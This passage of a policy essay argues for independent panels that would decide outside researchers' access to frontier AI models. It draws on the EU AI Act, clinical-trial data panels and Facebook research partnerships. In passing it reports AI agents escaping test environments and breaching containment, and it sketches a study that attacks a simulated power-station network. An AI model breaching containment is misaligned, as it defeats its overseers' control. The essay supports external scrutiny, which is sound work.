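This gives an applicant an 84% chance of admission with five members, 65% with four and 34% with three. Real members influence one another, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. But a developer that got two members excluded for alleged conflicts of interest could more than halve an applicant's chances without commenting on her project.

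### Appeals and published refusals

Both sides should be able to appeal to people who didn't make the first decision. It is harder to decide whether access should wait for the ruling. If every appeal by the developer suspends the project, the developer gets a temporary veto, and a delay of a few months may be all it needs. But if access never waits, harm could occur before the ruling. The appeal body could let low-risk work begin, such as writing code on a mock model, and hold back only the parts that couldn't be undone. It would also need a short deadline for ruling.

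Liang and colleagues recommend openness unless there are compelling reasons for secrecy, and leave it to the board to decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and names. When the panel refuses a proposal, it could publish its reason, the vote, how long the decision took and a summary of the developer's objection. Readers might then notice, for example, that one developer had opposed every study of deception. The researcher should be able to keep her name and the details of her idea private, because a rival could otherwise take the idea to another developer.

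### One application and five members

Suppose the power-station researcher applies to a panel with these rules. She wants to fine-tune a closed model on a few dozen solved problems and change its activations while it answers test-like questions. All the attacks will stay in the enclave and run against a simulated control network. She asks to take out only success rates and one linear probe.

The developer raises three objections within its ten days: that someone might steal the fine-tuned copy, that the activations would reveal the model's architecture, and that its own staff have already done a similar study. The panel dismisses the third because it isn't a permitted ground. It accepts that the first two are real risks but finds that she can reduce them. The fine-tuned copy must stay on the host's machines, and the interface must use neutral labels for layers. The members then vote.

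| Member | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control-systems engineer | Approve | The test problems are realistic |
| Specialist in model internals | Approve | Prompts alone couldn't answer the question |
| Lawyer | Approve | The new conditions meet the developer's valid objections |
| Security specialist | Refuse | Nobody has tested the simulated network's isolation |
| Public-interest member | No answer | |

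Three approvals are enough, so the panel grants access over the developer's objection. If a substitute had taken the public-interest member's place, the substitute's vote couldn't have changed the result.

The result is still uncomfortable, because three people have outvoted the only member who specialises in security. More votes wouldn't really fix this. A better rule would let the majority decide whether a study is worthwhile, but make containment a condition of every dangerous project regardless of the vote, so that an engineer has to test the network before the host gives the researcher access.

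### Why today's enclaves can't enforce the vote

OpenMined's current procedure for double-blind tests would have ended the project at the developer's first objection, because both parties have to approve the code. Let $d$ be 1 if the developer approves and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e$ be the same for the evaluator. The enclave runs the job only if

$$d \times e = 1$$

If $d$ is 0, the product is 0 whatever the evaluator does. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that in deployments up to then, owners could approve or deny every research question. They think the technology is good enough that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive excuses for companies to refuse access. That's a bit too strong given the later attacks on enclave hardware, but they are right that software with a built-in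 veto can't secure access from an unwilling owner. They suggest legislation as a backstop.

For the panel of five, with votes $p_1$ to $p_5$, the rule would have to be

$$e = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5 \geq 3$$

The project no longer needs the developer's approval, but it still needs the evaluator's because she has to protect her own questions. To enforce the rule, the enclave's software could contain the five members' public keys and count the valid signatures on the approved project. Everyone could use the attestation to check that the software requires three of these signatures and doesn't also require the developer's.

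An exploratory study may involve hundreds of runs, too many for the panel's members to approve one by one. They would have to approve limits instead, such as which layers the researcher may change and how much data may leave the enclave, and somebody would then check each run against those limits. If the developer's staff did the checking, they could restore the developer's veto by finding something wrong with every run.

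Even if the approval rule lets the panel overrule the developer, a developer that hosts the machine could accept the panel's decision and then block access by shutting the machine down for maintenance.

One solution is a neutral host, such as a public computing centre, that holds the model under a contract the developer can't cancel at will. An enclave loses its memory keys when it stops, so the host would need an encrypted copy of the weights and a way to unlock it with the panel's approval. If only the developer could reload the model, it could block access after any restart. The contract would also have to cover future models, or the panel would eventually control access only to old ones.

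The other solution is to require the developer by law to provide the access that the panel approved, and to fine it for obstructing the work. The model would stay on the developer's machines, and developers have good reason to prefer that to sending the weights to another data centre. But a regulator would need to recognise less obvious obstruction, such as a very slow connection or a subtly different version of the model. A legal duty seems more realistic for the most capable models, since few developers would hand over their best weights by choice. A neutral host would suit older models, where a theft would matter less.

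### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission already has the legal power to demand access to a model. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The office can also evaluate a model to check whether its developer is following the Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a developer that doesn't give access faces a fine.

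The implementing regulation of July 2026 lists what the Commission can demand, including the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the service and require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which addresses two ways a developer could quietly obstruct it. On paper, this is more than any assessor embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI has obtained.

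The developer doesn't choose the experts and can't veto them. It can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert isn't qualified or independent, and the European Commission decides. The developer's objection is enough to end an appointment only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This is very close to the power an independent admission panel would need.

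The Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff, ownership or resources. These links don't automatically disqualify an expert. But METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers, so the evaluators who know frontier models best may be among the harder to appoint.

### The scientific panel

The Act also has a panel of experts, though it doesn't decide on access. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. *Article 68* requires them to be independent of every AI developer. The panel advises the AI Office on methods and on which models pose systemic risks. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a risk, which may lead to an evaluation under Article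 92. The Commission can appoint panel members as experts without advertising the position.

The panel counts as advisory in the comparison above, but it advises the regulator, the Commission, rather than the developer. The Commission can ignore the panel's alerts, but if it acts on one, the developer has to comply.

The power-station researcher can't apply to the scientific panel to run her own study. She could answer a call for experts, and the Commission might appoint her, but she would be investigating the Commission's question on its behalf. She would have to keep confidential information secret, and Article 92 gives her no right to publish. If the Commission wasn't interested in power stations, or thought an evaluation would cause too much trouble with Washington, she would have nobody else to ask. Article 92 lets a government examine a model against the developer's wishes, whereas an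 admission panel would let researchers do the same to pursue questions that neither the government nor the developer had thought of.

Article 92 may not cover every model either. Some legal experts argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, outsiders could use Article 92 to examine an unreleased model only after such an escape.

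### Enforcement up to December 2026

Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to a similar offer.

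Since then the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and that weak safety measures can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

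On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the first steps are always requests for information, but that investigations are also possible.

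The scientific panel contributed some of those questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment and explain what they had changed afterwards. It doesn't mention an evaluation under Article 92, and as of early December the Commission hadn't announced one or said it had appointed experts to carry one out.

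Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and under the Act, the Office is expected to try information requests before it evaluates a model for compliance. Still, the Commission was asking companies to describe their own failures when it had the power to send someone to check. It was also working out how outsiders should examine models. On 27 November the European AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. Its questions included who could grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report.

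## What independent panels have done with company data

Drug companies have faced similar questions about outside researchers for more than a decade. A company that tests a drug holds the records of every patient in its trials, but doctors usually see only a paper with averages. An outsider who doubts the averages needs the records. Ross (2024), in *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project*, gives reasons for doubt: about half of all clinical trials are never published, and the published papers report about 65% of the safety data incompletely.

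### Johnson & Johnson and the Yale project

In 2014 the drug and device maker Johnson & Johnson let the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project decide who could use records from the company's clinical trials. According to CenterWatch's *Janssen R&D launches novel trial data sharing agreement with Yale*, no company had previously let a completely independent third party decide every request. The YODA Project had started three years earlier with a single spinal-surgery product from Medtronic.

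Yale makes the final decision on the criteria for access and on each application (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data*). Several clinical researchers at Yale read each proposal without knowing who wrote it or who is funding the work. They check that it has a clear scientific purpose and that the requested data can answer the question. Johnson & Johnson also reads the proposal without the applicant's name and reports whether the data exist, whether it can anonymize them, and whether its own staff have already done something similar.

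The company's report informs the applicant but doesn't bind Yale. In one case, a researcher wanted to study why patients with certain cancers had failed the screening for trials. The company warned that the records didn't always include the reason, and the researcher went ahead anyway. Yale posts its own review and the company's report online for each project.

Johnson & Johnson therefore can't refuse a project because it dislikes the question, but researchers can only get data from trials that are available. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 trials that weren't on the public list, and 83 of them were unavailable, none because of concerns about anonymity. Of these, 43 were still running, had ended less than 18 months earlier, or involved a product that regulators hadn't yet approved. Another 25 fell outside the agreed scope, and for 11 a partner company hadn't consented.

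Applicants who submitted a full request nearly always succeeded. In the first four years, Yale received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data and approved 90. It sent 36 back for revision and rejected none. By April 2024, Ross counted 385 requests, 368 approvals and two rejections. Applicants had withdrawn 11, usually because the data didn't exist or couldn't be made anonymous, and four were still under review.

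Inquiries about unlisted trials got an answer in a median of 15 days, but Ross and colleagues don't say how long a full request took. One researcher asked for all 123 trials then on the list, learned that preparing the data would take more than six months, and settled for the trials that were ready.

Approval also did not guarantee a result. Of the 82 projects that had received data by August 2018, 11 had led to a publication and researchers had abandoned 19. Some researchers had run out of time, and others lacked the statistical skill to work on the secure platform, where users could analyse the records but not download them. The platform sometimes closed without warning and lost their work, and adding data from other companies' trials was hard. Yale later changed the platform and began checking every year whether each project was still active. By January 2025 it had approved 431 proposals,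 which had led to 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025).

Researchers get better publication terms than most AI evaluators do. They must make their findings public, and the terms don't give Johnson & Johnson a right to approve the text. They must send their manuscripts to Yale before publication, mainly so that Yale can keep track of projects. They must also tell the company about notable safety results, because the law requires manufacturers to report these to regulators.

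It is harder to say whether any of those papers hurt the company. Ross reports that replications have supported the original studies, and that nobody has published a "spurious" safety finding that disrupted patient care. The trials may have been sound, but Johnson & Johnson funds the project, and the data agreement forbids using the records for litigation, which keeps out the lawyers who would search hardest for evidence of harm. Ross's statement also covers only replications. In 2018, about a quarter of the requests were to check earlier research, while many more were to study new questions.

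### A panel that reads proposals after the companies do

ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, a website that several drug companies share, also has an independent review panel, but its panel reviews requests later in the process. The site's page *Review of Requests* describes three stages. First, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research and runs the panel's secretariat, checks that the application is complete and that the team includes a statistician. The companies whose trial data the researcher wants then examine the proposal. Finally, the panel reviews the proposals that pass both checks.

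At the second stage, a company can turn down a proposal because the patients' consent doesn't cover it or the data aren't available. It can also object that the study would compete with its own publication plan, an objection it could use to keep an important question for its own authors. In exceptional circumstances, some companies can also cite a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. The applicant receives the reason for a refusal, and the site publishes it. Applicants can't appeal a rejection by the panel.

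The site's *Metrics* page shows what happened to each of the 757 proposals that researchers submitted from May 2013 to the start of April 2024. The totals below come from adding up the stages on that page.

| Outcome by April 2024 | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Data prepared for the researcher | 374 |
| Researcher withdrew or stopped replying before then | 218 |
| Panel rejected the proposal or advised resubmission | 91 |
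| Proposal failed the checks before the panel stage | 26 |
| Researcher didn't accept the data agreement | 4 |
| Still in progress | 44 |

The companies seem to have made little use of their most worrying power, which is to refuse a proposal because of a conflict of interest or competition. Only two of the 26 early refusals were made on those grounds. The panel approved 484 of the 575 proposals it decided, or 84%, and probably invited many of the other 91 applicants to resubmit. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* covers the site's first 172 proposals from June 2014 onwards, of which the panel sent back 17 for resubmission and declined only two outright.

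Nearly twice as many researchers withdrew as were turned away. The figures don't include reasons for withdrawing. Some researchers probably lost interest or funding, and others may have withdrawn after a company commented on their plan. If a company informally discouraged a researcher at the second stage and the researcher gave up, the table would count that as a withdrawal, so the low number of formal refusals is weaker evidence of openness than it looks.

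The companies also kept control over which trials the site listed. By September 2022, researchers had asked about roughly 1,790 unlisted trials, and the companies had refused 1,034 of them, or 58%. The panel has no part in these decisions, so it may never see a proposal from a researcher who wants data from an unlisted trial.

The site tells applicants to expect a decision about 90 days after they submit. For proposals from 2021, the early checks took two months on average, the panel only one month and the data agreement about six weeks. The full wait for data averaged 5.5 months, though only four proposals had completed the process when the site calculated this.

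These proposals had produced 129 publications by April 2024, at least one with findings clearly unfavorable to a company. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), outside researchers examined a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Doctors had argued for years about the drug's effects on the heart. The researchers obtained patients' records from 34 GSK trials through the site, as they describe in The BMJ's *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* (2021).

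Rosiglitazone raised cardiovascular risk, especially the risk of heart failure, though the evidence on heart attacks was more mixed. The estimated risk fell when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries, according to Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*. An outside reviewer with only the published summaries could therefore have underestimated the danger, which is a good argument for access to the underlying data.

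GSK had also given critics access to trial data without leaving the decision to a panel. In 2013 the company took about five weeks to approve a plan to reanalyse Study 329, an old trial of its antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The resulting paper, *Restoring Study 329* (2015), concluded that the drug hadn't worked in these patients and had increased harms, contrary to the favourable account published in 2001. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*, GSK replied that the risk was widely known and that the label had carried clear warnings for over a decade.

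Study 329 is evidence that outside access to company data can produce unfavourable findings without an independent panel. GSK could have refused the team access but granted it. However, the team had to work through a remote desktop, and two of its members complained publicly about this in a letter to the BMJ, *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* (Jureidini and Nardo, 2014). The remote desktop was much the same kind of controlled environment as an AI researcher enclave.

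### Social Science One and the missing users

Facebook faced demands for its data after the 2016 American election, when it emerged that Russian actors had used the site to spread disinformation. In 2018 a group of academics set up Social Science One, which was supposed to give researchers data on how people shared links without exposing any individual. Academics selected the projects and Facebook had no vote, so the admission process was about as independent as the Yale project's.

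But Facebook had to build the dataset, so it could delay or shrink the data without rejecting anybody. More than a year and a half after the project started, researchers still didn't have all the data they had been promised. According to a statement carried by the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, Facebook had instead supplied a "light" version with very little scientific value. Some researchers also got access to CrowdTangle, a tool for following public pages, but it couldn't replace the data on what ordinary users did.

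The fuller dataset that followed covered every web address publicly shared at least 100 times since the start of 2017. It broke down views, clicks, shares and reactions by age, country, gender and political leaning. The project remained small. About three dozen researchers joined its monthly call with Facebook in September 2021, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which relays a Washington Post story.

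On that call, Facebook apologised for an error in the American figures. It had left out everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect, about half of its users in the United States. Figures for other countries were unaffected. Researchers had been using the flawed data for roughly two years, and nobody knew how many papers it had affected. The error could easily distort a study of misinformation, because people with no detectable political leaning probably don't read the same links as committed partisans.

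According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the problem by comparing the data Facebook gave to researchers with a report it had just published on its most popular posts. The totals didn't match. Without the public report, he would have had nothing to compare the data with. Facebook called the omission a technical error, and there is no sign that it was deliberate.

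Allen and colleagues had published *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, which used the dataset, only weeks before the announcement. In an addendum, they describe accepting an invitation to find out how the error had affected their results. They had little honest alternative, since Facebook had the missing records.

The most visible result against Facebook was thus the discovery that its data were wrong. Selecting researchers independently couldn't fix the faulty data. It may have made the problem worse for readers, who could reasonably have assumed from the academics' involvement that someone outside the company had checked the numbers.

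### Meta's 2020 election studies

While problems with the link dataset continued, Facebook agreed to a closer partnership with outside academics. They would design experiments on real users around the 2020 presidential election, and company staff would help run them. The team was chosen without an open application process, so there are no acceptance figures to compare with Yale's. Facebook renamed its parent company Meta in 2021, before any results came out.

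The academics took no money from Meta. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who co-chaired the group, told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was crucial to their independence. Michael Wagner, a communication professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer of the process. He was free to comment on it in public, but he had no vote on admission and couldn't order Meta to hand anything over.

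Meta owned the data and ran the site, so it could have refused many of the academics' requests. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it provided virtually everything they asked for and didn't try to influence their research. Several Meta employees were co-authors. This is a better record than Social Science One's, even though Meta had, if anything, more control over this project.

The partners announced the project in August 2020 and hoped to publish in the summer of 2021, but the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 extended the work. The first four papers did not appear until July 2023, in *Science* and *Nature*, with another twelve still to come. For three of the four, the researchers changed how Facebook worked for some users and compared their political views and behaviour with those of other users.

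The results suited Meta quite well. Changing people's feeds and removing reshared posts did not reduce polarisation, and people knew less about politics without the reshared posts, as Wagner noted in remarks quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence that the platform's key features alone had no meaningful effect on political attitudes. According to Tech Policy Press, some of the academics disagreed with this reading. They could say so publicly, but to a much smaller audience than Meta's.

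The best-known judgment on the project is Wagner's article in *Science*, which he discussed with Tech Policy Press. He called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it wasn't a model for future work with companies. He described the arrangement as "independence by permission", meaning that the academics had been independent because Meta let them be. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* adds that he found flaws in the process but thought Meta had mostly kept its promises.

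If a company gives outsiders the data they want and doesn't interfere with their conclusions, its power to do otherwise doesn't make their papers wrong. But the permission ended, and Tech Policy Press later reported that there was no similar partnership for the 2024 election and that Meta had made its platforms harder for academics to study. A researcher who wanted to know whether the 2020 results still held had no right to repeat the experiment.

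A dispute about Facebook's feed also made one of the favourable findings less certain. The study compared people who saw the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, with people who saw posts in order of time. It found that the algorithm wasn't a major driver of misinformation during the election. This was something of a surprise after years of research suggesting the opposite, according to a summary carried by NYU.

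Around the election, however, Meta had taken emergency "break glass" measures, some of which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the usual feed. Critics later argued that the study had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean version of the algorithmic one. The finding could be accurate for those weeks and still make the algorithmic feed look better than it normally was.

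Although the academics could control their questions, methods and conclusions, Meta controlled the product they were studying and could change it during the experiment. Some changes were probably sensible for a company worried about election violence. For the research, outsiders needed a dated list of the changes and a way to test how much difference each one made. Tech Policy Press complains that very little about the measures is public.

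### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union legally requires social media platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give "vetted researchers" data that they don't publish, rather than leaving access to the companies' permission. The requirement comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which Harrington and Vermeulen cited as a model for AI. A public authority in each country, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides who qualifies. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the coordinators as independent of the platforms. Coimisiún na Meán has an especially large workload because many of the biggest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

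The Act sets conditions for both the researcher and the project. She must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the outcome, disclose her funding and be able to protect the data. The access must be necessary for studying risks to society in the EU or ways to reduce them, and she must agree to publish her results free of charge. An application goes through these steps:

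1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the coordinator in her own country or directly to the one in the platform's country. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to begin at home because it expects so many applications.
2. The home coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards it. The coordinator in the platform's country makes the final decision, normally within about 80 working days of the application.
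3. If that coordinator approves the researcher, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment, and only because it lacks the data or sees a serious risk to its security or secrets. It must also suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs.
4. The coordinator has 15 days to accept or reject the amendment, and sets the date by which the platform must comply.

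The coordinator can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The platform has no veto at any stage. It can argue that a request would reveal a trade secret, but the coordinator decides whether to accept that argument.

The European Commission's delegated act, which contains the detailed rules, also deals with the catalogue problem from the drug trials. Platforms have to publish lists of the data they hold. The lists needn't be complete, but researchers can also request unlisted data if they know or can guess that it exists.

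The system opened on 28 October 2025, and the early results were poor. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team describes applying to the Dutch coordinator for TikTok data that same day. The Irish coordinator answered on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. Although two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot that discussed the procedure at length, the application had failed on five of seven counts, without TikTok needing to object.

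By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 applications and no researcher had received data, according to a European Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving as guidance developed. The day before, the Commission and several coordinators had met the platforms to help get the first requests started (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

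After nearly seven months, Article 40 had produced no papers and no result for or against any platform. That isn't long for a new legal procedure, and Meta's voluntary partnership took almost three years to publish anything. But the Act was supposed to replace schemes that depended on the companies' goodwill, and its first applicants waited almost four months for a decision that no social network had a part in. A regulator independent of the company can still be slow, or set a standard that experienced researchers fail to meet.

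### Lessons that carry over to AI

An AI panel would need power over which models are available as well as which researchers get access. Drug companies that let a panel judge proposals rarely lost control of anything sensitive, because they had already decided which trials the panel could offer. An AI developer could do the same by offering its older public models and withholding its new and internal ones. Under a rule like Article 40's, which is better, the panel could consider a request for any model, including one the developer hasn't mentioned.

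An exclusion like the one for recent trials would do more damage in AI. Data from a trial that Johnson & Johnson withholds for 18 months is usually still useful afterwards, because doctors may prescribe the drug for decades. A frontier model may go from unreleased prototype to retirement in 18 months, so a panel that had to wait that long could end up with research on a model that nobody uses.

The order of the reviews also matters. The panel keeps the decision if the developer only comments on applications, as Johnson & Johnson does. But if the developer reads applications first and filters them, as drug companies do on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the panel can choose only among projects the developer tolerates. Hiding applicants' names, as Yale does, would also help the critics whom a developer is most likely to reject, although in a small field like AI evaluation it's easy to guess who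 wrote a proposal.

Someone independent also has to check what the company supplies. Giglietto caught Facebook's error because he had a second set of figures. The power-station researcher could run a similar check on a model already on sale by sending the same few hundred harmless prompts to the enclave copy and the public service. A large difference in the answers would suggest that the developer had given her a different model or different settings. She would have no public version to compare with an internal model, so she would have to rely on attestation and the developer's records.

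The trial platforms also showed a problem that enclaves could have. Many approved projects produced nothing, partly because the secure software was awkward and researchers had other work. An AI panel could have a very high approval rate and still lead to few findings if researchers spent months struggling with a remote desktop. Funding engineers to help them may be more useful than adding another round of review.

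### Where AI models are different

A clinical trial dataset doesn't change after the trial ends, so two teams can analyse the same records ten years apart, and if they disagree, a third can find out why. An AI developer can update a model, its filters or its hidden instructions in an afternoon, much as Meta changed its feed. The agreement for an AI study therefore has to require the developer to preserve the exact version studied and record any change to the system around it. Clinical panels have had little reason to develop rules for such changes.

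Models also cost much more to share. One more analyst adds little to the cost of a dataset once a company has prepared it, so Yale can approve nearly every sound proposal. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, keeping a trillion-weight model running on 13 of them for one researcher for 90 days would cost

$$13 \times 24 \times 90 \times \$3 = \$84{,}240$$

and fine-tuning it would cost considerably more. Researchers could share a running model, as they do on NDIF, but a popular programme would still run out of machines. An AI panel would have to turn down good proposals or put them in order, which is a much more contestable job than deciding whether a study makes sense. Whoever paid for the computing could also influence the panel's decisions by setting the budget.

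The trial panels' good safety record is the part of their experience that applies least to AI. Ross reports no breaches of patients' privacy at Yale and no use of the data in lawsuits or commerce. But the records were anonymous and sat on a locked platform, and the worst likely outcomes, though serious, were that someone would identify a patient or publish a false alarm about a drug. Approving 96% of requests is sensible for such records, but it could be reckless for requests to train the refusals out of a model that is good at hacking, because someone could then use the model to attack a power station.

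Data panels mostly rely on contracts, and a researcher who breaks one can lose access or face a lawsuit. This works fairly well when the harm comes from what a person does with the data afterwards. But an AI system can cause harm during the approved study itself, as the breaches of July 2026 showed, even if the researcher has kept to the contract. Panels of clinical scientists never needed a member who could test whether a network was cut off from the internet.

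## Whether panel admission makes outside findings more credible

A developer that let a panel decide on admission would take on more risk than Johnson & Johnson did. In return, people might be more inclined to believe what outsiders report about its models, including the good news. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A developer that chooses its evaluators can favour lenient ones.
2. Readers know this, so they discount what those evaluators report.
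3. If a panel chooses the evaluators, the developer can no longer favour anyone.
4. Readers should therefore discount the reports less.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns of the same favouritism and recommends giving early access to auditors the developer hasn't selected. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) also wants a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, and proposes an oversight board that could discipline bad auditors.

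### What a clean report is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of evaluator could matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, for instance because it can write working attacks on power stations. Both groups of evaluators give a safe model a clean report 90% of the time, but the developer's evaluators miss an unsafe model 60% of the time and the panel's miss it 30%.

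If $m$ is the chance of missing an unsafe model, Bayes' rule gives the reader's new estimate after a clean report:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2 \times m}{0.2 \times m + 0.8 \times 0.9}$$

After a clean report from the developer's evaluators, the reader's estimate is 0.12 divided by 0.84, or about 14%. After one from the panel's evaluators, it is 0.06 divided by 0.78, or about 8%. The panel's clean report lowers the estimate by about twice as much.

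Readers have reason to discount clean reports even if only some of the developer's evaluators are lenient. Suppose half are careful and miss 30% of unsafe models, while the other half miss 90%. The average is still 60%, and a reader who can't tell the two groups apart has to give every clean report the same low weight. This is unfair to the careful evaluators and to a developer whose model is safe. A developer confident that its model is safe therefore has a selfish reason to want a panel.

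### What a criticism is worth

An evaluator who hopes the developer will invite her back will probably criticise it only when she is very sure. So suppose the developer's evaluators raise false alarms about only 5% of safe models, while the panel's evaluators still do so for 10%, perhaps because some of them applied hoping to find a fault. Suppose also that 200 out of 1,000 models are unsafe.

| Invented example, 1,000 models | Developer's evaluators | Panel's evaluators |
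|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models they criticise | 80 | 140 |
| Safe models they criticise | 40 | 80 |
| Chance that a criticised model is unsafe | 67% | 64% |
| Chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe | 14% | 8% |

A criticism from the developer's own evaluators is now slightly stronger evidence than one from the panel's, but only if the developer's evaluators raise false alarms less than about 5.7% of the time. If they raised them as often as the panel's evaluators do, their criticism would lift the estimate to just 50%. In either case, the panel's evaluators find 60 more unsafe models.

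A panel would thus do most to increase the value of clean reports and the number of faults that evaluators find. It wouldn't necessarily make any particular criticism more credible. When METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, readers had little reason to suspect them of being too harsh on the company that had given them access.

### Whether readers notice

The argument also depends on readers adjusting for conflicts of interest. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, tested whether they do, using academic economists and a representative sample of the American public. They described a study's finding, asked people how much they believed it, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how that changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average.

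One of the studies was about whether a ride-sharing company did a city more good than harm. When people learned that the data came from a company in the industry and weren't public, their trust fell by 27% if the result favoured the industry and by 13% if it didn't. They discounted good news about the industry more than bad news and, judging by the invented numbers, they were right to. But the bad news also lost credibility, although the company had no obvious reason to encourage it.

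Control over publication reduced trust more than any other conflict in the survey, including a consulting fee of $1 million. In one example, a credit card company supplied the data for a study of digital payments. Trust fell by 52% when the company kept a right to review the paper before release, and rose by 12% when it waived that right. None of the examples concerned who selected the researcher, so they are only indirect evidence about panels. Still, they suggest that a developer could gain at least as much credibility by giving up approval of reports as by giving up control over admission.

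The sizes of these effects are less reliable than the pattern. Barrios and colleagues assigned percentages to verbal answers, such as a 20% fall for "somewhat" less trust. Asking people directly how a conflict changes their trust also encourages them to say that it does.

Readers seem to react much less to funding disclosures when nobody prompts them. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 Dutch psychiatrists each judged one version of a summary of an invented drug trial. About half of the versions disclosed that a drug company had paid for the trial. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet when asked afterwards, they strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results. *Reporting funding source or conflict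 of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on doctors' confidence.

Many readers probably know about the problem in general but don't apply it to the report they are reading. A panel wouldn't raise their trust, because the problem never lowered it. But it could make the reports more deserving of that trust, which is arguably more important. A minister who believes every clean report is much safer if the evaluators miss 30% of unsafe models than if they miss 60%.

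Sponsors do seem to influence findings. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was much smaller in randomised trials than in observational studies, possibly because researchers running trials have less freedom to choose their methods as they go. AI evaluators might get some of the same protection by committing to their tests in advance, regardless of who selected the evaluators.

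### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors report more honestly when their clients don't choose them comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't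 taking all the required samples.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. For about half of them, which the researchers picked at random, four things changed:

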